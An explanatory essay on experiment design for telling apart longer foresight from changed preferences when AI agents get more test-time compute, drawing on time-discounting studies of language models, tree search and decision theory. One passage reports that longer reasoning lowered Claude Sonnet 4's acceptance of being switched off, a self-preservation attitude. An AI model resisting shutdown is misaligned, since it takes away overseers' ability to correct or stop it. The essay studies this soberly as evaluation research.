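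Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but without intermediate reasoning even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half of its runs without error by turn 15. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} .$$

At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps; at 99.9 per cent, about 693.

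In practice, accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues replaced models' earlier answers with versions that contained more or fewer mistakes, and found that models made more new mistakes when their history contained more old ones. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could perform in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 and other large models could not manage more than six without it, while GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432 with it, both with at least 80 per cent accuracy. These 2025 results probably overstate how many dependent steps the models could follow, because a model can work out a sum in parts and in any order.

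A foresight experiment should therefore score the agent's choice, not its final reward. An agent that chooses to wait for a reward of 10 and then makes a mistake at the sixth stage has not been short-sighted.

It can also be sensible for an agent to take the nearer gain if it makes mistakes when carrying out a plan. Suppose an agent can take 6 now or earn 10 by carrying out eight steps, and gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. It will complete all eight about 43 per cent of the time, so trying for the 10 is worth 4.3 on average. A patient agent that knows its error rate should take the 6, and switch to trying for the 10 once its accuracy per step exceeds about 93.8 per cent. If more compute raises its accuracy past this point, it will start choosing the later reward, even though it foresaw that reward all along. To rule out better execution as the reason for the change, the experimenter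 can have a program carry out the steps once the agent has chosen, and tell the agent so in advance.

### A stopping rule

A plateau should count as evidence of a short-horizon preference only if the experiment passes all of these checks:

1. The agent finishes its answers, and the tokens it uses rise at least tenfold across the plateau.
2. At those doses, the agent solves tasks with the same required lookahead when the reward arrives soon.
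3. The agent correctly forecasts what each option leads to, including the changes along the way, and expects the later reward to arrive.
4. The agent still takes the nearer gain when the task states both outcomes in full, a program keeps track of the state, and a program carries out the chosen plan.
5. The agent switches to the larger reward when the experimenter shortens the payoff delay and leaves the reasoning unchanged.

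The second check rules out a general lack of lookahead, and the last shows that the choice depends on the delay. An agent that takes the smaller reward even when both arrive at the same time may have misunderstood the task or may be pursuing another goal.

The experimenter can also use the rule to decide when to stop adding compute. AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still allows a model to solve harder tasks. In a foresight experiment, the experimenter can instead check whether the agent forecasts accurately and makes the same choices at two doses at least ten times apart. If the forecasts are still wrong or still improving, the experimenter should raise the dose or supply the missing information. If they are accurate and the other checks hold, more compute is unlikely to reveal anything that would change the choice, and the height of the plateau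 can help measure how strongly the agent discounts.

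## Can extra compute change what an agent wants as well as how far it sees?

In some small language models, extra compute seems to change the preferences they state. Turning on reasoning changes how they choose between sums of money on different dates, even though the question lists every outcome, so there is nothing to foresee. In search programs, the reward stays fixed, but extra simulations change what the search effectively maximises. The exclusion assumption is therefore only approximately true, and a rising dose-response curve can have causes other than longer foresight.

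### Four reasons for the same shift

Suppose an agent chooses between a reward of 3 now and a reward of 10 after four steps, and it waits more often when given more compute. The table lists four possible causes.

| What changed | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's values | It knew about the 10 all along. Its discount factor rises from 0.7 to 0.9 per step, so the 10 is now worth 6.6 to it instead of 2.4. | Its choices shift even when the task states both outcomes in full. |
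| How far the same values reach | Its lookahead grows from two steps to four, so it sees the 10 for the first time. | The shift disappears when the task states both outcomes. |
| The means it knows | It knew about the 10 but thought that getting it would cost 8. It now finds a way that costs 1. | The shift disappears when the experimenter describes the cheaper way at every dose. |
| The noise in its choices | It valued waiting more highly from the start but waited only 60 per cent of the time. It now waits 98 per cent of the time. | It already waited more than half the time at the lowest dose, and its other choices become more consistent too. |

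Only a change in values breaks the exclusion assumption. New means and reduced noise leave it intact, but they can still mislead an experimenter who attributes every rise to longer foresight. New means are easy to overlook because stating the outcomes doesn't reveal them. The coding agent that found fixes in the stored history at high effort had the same goal at low effort but hadn't looked there.

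### Tests with dated money

Choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later test the assumption directly, because they need almost no lookahead. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave such choices to open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In one set of questions, the later sum was $25, $55 or $85 after 7 to 180 days, and the alternative was a smaller sum today. In a second set, both sums could be delayed. They then fitted the share of later choices with

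$$P(\text{later}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_d d + b_r r)}} ,$$

where *d* is the extra delay in days and *r* is the premium, the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one. A model is indifferent when the premium equals

$$r^* = -\frac{b_0 + b_d d}{b_r} .$$

*r*\* should rise with the delay for anyone who discounts the future. It did not rise in most of the models, including several that reasoned first. In Qwen3-4B with thinking on, *r*\* fell as the delay grew, as if a longer wait needed less compensation. Qwen3-8B behaved most like an ordinary discounter, with or without thinking, but its line of indifference differed between the two modes.

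Reduced noise alone would not move that line, because it would multiply all three coefficients by the same factor, which cancels out in *r*\*. In Qwen3-8B, thinking therefore seems to have changed the rate at which the model traded time for money. Thinking did reduce noise in other tasks. When the choice was between a gamble and a sure sum, the choices of models without thinking often depended little on which was worth more on average, while models with thinking switched sharply where the two were equal.

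However, switching thinking on changes more than the amount of thinking. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", explains that the switch also changes the template around the prompt, whereas a cap on the thinking budget changes only the number of thinking tokens. It therefore bases its dose-response claims only on capped budgets. Tak and colleagues themselves propose varying the thinking budget as a next step.

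### More reasoning, less patience?

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, estimated models' hyperbolic discount rate *k* using a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money today and more money later. At rate *k*, a reward *A* after *D* days is worth *A*/(1 + *kD*) today. Without written reasoning, the models were very patient by this measure, with a *k* of 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, compared with about 0.013 for people.

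A second method gave a different result. For each question, the researchers varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, and looked for the amount at which the model changed its answer.

| | Questions with a switching point | Median *k* at those points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, answer only | 26 of 27 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 10 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B, answer only | 8 of 27 | 0.057 |
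| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 12 of 27 | 0.046 |

Reasoning made the smaller model less willing to wait. In one case, it took $31 today over $620 in a week, which implies a *k* above 2.7, about a thousand times the questionnaire's estimate. When the later sum was $85, one reason it gave for not waiting was possible inflation over the seven days. The medians understate these refusals to wait because they leave out every question without a switching point.

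The reasoning probably didn't change any stable value. When asked to answer as a heroin-dependent patient, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later sum was $925. Both times, it gave almost the same argument for taking the money today. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that these models lack a coherent preference function. If so, whether compute changed their values has no clear answer, but the experimenter still has a problem because the choices changed for a reason other than foresight.

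Larger models choose more coherently between sooner and later rewards. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one, two or five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option was listed first. Several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. With no deadline, GPT-5.4 chose the later reward in 62.5 per cent of cases when it was $100,000 and in all cases when it was $300,000, as a model that weighs delay against reward should.

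The order of the options still mattered for some of the stronger models. With no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the ten-year option when it came second but only 23 per cent of the time when it came first. An experimenter who used only one order could have concluded that this model was very patient or very impatient, depending on which order it was.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar instability in choices about risk. They had twelve models choose between investments by answering with a single token and, for the open models, read the internal scores behind the choice. A model picks option *i*, with score *u<sub>i</sub>*, with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>*u<sub>i</sub>*/τ</sup>. Because the temperature τ is a known sampling setting, the experimenter can separate preference from sampling noise. Models ranked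 the investments consistently, but the strength of a preference changed with an option's position in the list, or when the researchers added a plainly worse third option. Such changes reverse a choice only when the model is close to indifferent. If the model reasons before answering, it also samples the reasoning, so accounting for noise in the last token is no longer enough to isolate its preference.

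### Whose patience do the answers describe?

A language model asked to choose between sums of money paid at different times doesn't receive the money or experience the wait, and it may be answering on someone else's behalf. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's choices changed between prompts that encouraged it to focus on the future and prompts that encouraged it to focus on the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt was future-oriented. They may have been following the prompt's suggestion about what to value, which is useful in an assistant but is weak evidence of any patience of their own.

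Choices about when to receive money also depend on market interest rates. Taking $25 in a week instead of $24 today earns about 4 per cent in seven days, or more than 700 per cent a year with compounding. Anyone who can borrow at an ordinary rate should wait, however impatient they are, and borrow if they need cash now. A model that works this out only when given a lot of compute will look as if it has become more patient, even though it has only found a new way to pursue the same goal.

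*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) lists eight earlier studies of how language models value time or delay. One of them, by Cedro and colleagues, found that models differ in how they trade waiting time against money. None of the experiments described here compares a model's answers about money with its behavior in a task with many steps. A model might accept a six-month wait for a larger sum and still skip the tests on a program to finish sooner. It is therefore better for a foresight experiment to state the outcomes of its task than to use a discount rate from a questionnaire.

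### Changing time preference from inside the network

A model's preferences can change even when its weights stay fixed. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the choices of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 without training it or giving it more time. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes short-term from long-term choices, and added a multiple of it while the model processed the prompt. The strongest effective setting multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but adding slightly more made the model's writing worse. Subtracting the direction moved answers towards the short term.

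Reasoning tokens also alter a model's internal activity, so they could shift its time preference in a similar way. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not test this. An experimenter could measure activity along the same direction at each dose, but a change would be only weak evidence that the preference had shifted, because the layer where the researchers could best read the preference was not one of the layers where adding the pattern had the most effect.

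Stated attitudes on other subjects have also changed with reasoning length. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that with longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent, while o3's rose from 72 to 76 per cent. On questions about short-sighted reward, o3-mini moved away from the answers the test counts as desirable, but most results on the other safety questions were flat or noisy. For some models, the prompts also included instructions to "think harder", so the wording changed along with the reasoning budget. An apparent shift in values can also be inconsistency. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) split models' errors into a consistent part and a part that varies from run to run. The varying part made up a larger share when a model happened to reason for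 longer, but larger budgets set by the experimenters reduced that share. This is another reason to compare choices by the budget a model was given and not by how long it reasoned.

### How search weakens a trained habit

In Monte Carlo tree search, extra simulations reduce the influence of the trained policy network. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the way AlphaZero and MuZero divide their simulations among actions approximately solves a single maximisation problem. If *y*(*a*) is the share of simulations that go to action *a*, the search approximately maximises

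$$\sum_a y(a)\,q(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, y), \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N} .$$

Here *q*(*a*) is the search's estimate of the action's value, π is the trained policy, and KL measures how far *y* departs from π. |*A*| is the number of actions, *N* the number of simulations, and *c* a constant. The penalty for departing from the policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*.

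Suppose an agent's trained policy gives the nearer gain a probability of 90 per cent and waiting 10 per cent. The search's value estimates are 0.5 for the nearer gain and 0.6 for waiting, and they stay the same at every dose. With *c* = 1.25, the formula gives the following shares.

| Simulations | λ<sub>*N*</sub> | Share of simulations that go to waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 26% |
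| 1,000 | 0.04 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 89% |

A program that plays the action with the most simulations would switch to waiting somewhere between 100 and 1,000 simulations. Its reward and its estimate of what waiting is worth stay the same throughout. It switches because a short-sighted habit has less influence on its choice as search increases. Training might have given another agent a habit of waiting, and more search could then make that agent take the nearer gain.

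Experimenters can detect this by recording the value estimates as well as the choice. If waiting already had the higher estimate at the lowest dose, the search didn't need more foresight to rate it higher. Grill and colleagues describe a related delay. After a search discovers a valuable position, it may need many more simulations before the shares reflect the discovery. Until then, the agent acts as if it had not found the later reward. Their modified program computes its choice directly from the value estimates, which largely removes the delay, and its performance depended much less on the number of simulations.

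### When heavier search finds the mistakes

As in game-tree pathology, more search gives an agent more chances to find positions that its leaf evaluation overrates. Suppose a nearer gain is worth exactly 1, and waiting leads to branches that are all worth 0. The evaluation's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent uses the highest estimate as the value of waiting. It will choose to wait 16 per cent of the time if it examines one branch, 82 per cent if it examines ten, and 99 per cent if it examines thirty. The resulting curve looks like growing foresight even though every decision to wait is a mistake.

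Search over mathematical reasoning has the same weakness. Here a trained verifier scores partial solutions, much as a leaf evaluation scores positions. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), one such search began more than 20 per cent ahead of sampling complete solutions, but was about 5 per cent behind once the sample size reached 32. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) found that some forms of beam search got worse with a larger budget on problems unlike those the verifier was trained on, while sampling-based methods were more stable.

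Whether this counts as a change in what the agent wants depends on what the evaluation represents. If the evaluation only estimates a reward the designer specified, the agent is making an error. If the evaluation is the agent's only objective, more search helps the agent pursue that objective more effectively, including the parts nobody intended. The distinction is clear in a game with a known score but much less clear in a language model.

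One remedy is a new evaluation function, which removed the pathology from a board-splitting game in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013). A foresight experiment can likewise repeat each compute level with a second, separately trained evaluation function. If the agent waits with one and not the other, its choice probably depends on an error in one of them. Tasks in which waiting is the worse option can also expose such errors.

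### Bold with a short view, cautious with a long one

A longer view can change an agent's apparent attitude to risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies agents that maximise total reward but must stop when their budget reaches zero. Such an agent can't lose more than it has, which encourages gambling, but the prospect of losing all future rewards if it goes broke encourages caution.

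In one example, an AI assistant tries to keep a user satisfied, and the user leaves if satisfaction falls to zero. A moderate answer has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 points and otherwise loses 20, for an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer has a 95 per cent chance of gaining 10 points and otherwise loses 100, for an average gain of 4.5. But with one round and only 10 points left, neither answer can lose more than 10, so the averages become 8 and 9 and the assistant gives the detailed answer.

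Lookahead alone can reverse such a choice. In an invented example, an agent with a budget of 20 chooses between a safe action that earns 15 and a gamble. The gamble earns 20 with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise loses 200, although the agent can pay only what it has.

- Looking one round ahead, the agent values the gamble at 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 and the safe action at 15, so it gambles.
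- Looking two rounds ahead, it values a gamble followed by the safe action at 16 + 0.9 × 15 = 29.5 and two safe actions at 30, so it plays safe.

The agent adds up money in the same way at both amounts of compute, but an observer who fitted a separate attitude to risk at each amount would conclude that extra compute had made it more cautious. The control that states the outcomes must therefore mention that going broke ends the game, since that is the one consequence that matters.

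### Seeing more and choosing worse

*Preference at First Sight* (Liu, 2016) gives a general account of how seeing more of a decision tree reorders an agent's options while its underlying preferences stay fixed. At each point in the tree, the agent sees only some of the possible continuations. It values each option by the best visible endpoint that option leads to, picks the option with the highest value, and looks again from there. If going left is worth 1 in itself and going right is worth 2, the agent goes right. If it can also see that going left leads to something worth 3, it goes left.

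Seeing more outcomes doesn't always lead to a better result. In Liu's example, Alice moves left (L) or right (R) twice, and she ranks the four outcomes RR, LL, RL, LR from best to worst. If she at first sees only LR and RL, she goes right, then discovers RR and gets her favourite. If she also sees LL at the start, she goes left and ends with her second choice. If she sees all four at the start, she goes right and gets RR.

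Alice's first move therefore changes from right to left and back to right as her view widens. A dose-response curve that rises and then falls is not enough to show that an agent's values changed, and neither is a worse outcome at a higher dose.

### Conclusions that survive a drift in values

The exclusion assumption need not hold exactly. In the choice between 3 now and 10 after four steps, an agent is patient enough to wait if its discount factor is above about 0.74. If extra compute raises that factor from 0.80 to 0.95, the agent's values change, but it values the delayed 10 more than the immediate 3 at every dose of compute, so impatience can't explain why it took the 3 at a low dose.

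The experimenter can use this argument without knowing the discount factor, as long as the agent reliably takes the 10 at every dose when the task states both outcomes. Raising the later reward from 10 to 30 leaves more room for drift, because any discount factor above about 0.56 is then high enough. It also makes small effects of wording or order less likely to change the choice.

If the stated choices do switch from the nearer gain to the later one as compute increases, the overall rise in waiting is no longer evidence of limited foresight. Comparing tasks with the same rewards and payoff delay can still help, because a change in patience would affect them equally. If the agent, at the highest compute level, waits in 90 per cent of tasks with one event to trace but only 30 per cent of tasks with eight, the difference must come from something other than patience, most likely the difficulty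 of tracing the events.

The experimenter can also give an agent at a low dose of compute the forecast it made at a high dose. The forecast describes what the agent expects each option to lead to, with any recommendation removed. If the low-dose agent now waits for the later reward, it already cared about that reward but lacked the forecast. If it still takes the nearer gain while the high-dose agent waits, the extra compute changed something besides the forecast. The forecast should include how to get the reward as well as its size, or a newly discovered method will look like a change in values.

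If extra compute can change what an agent wants, a refusal to wait shows only that the agent was impatient at the level of compute where it refused. The reasoning itself may have produced the refusal, as seems to have happened when Qwen3-4B turned down $620. To conclude that the agent was also impatient at lower levels, the experimenter needs to see it refuse at those levels too, when both outcomes are stated.
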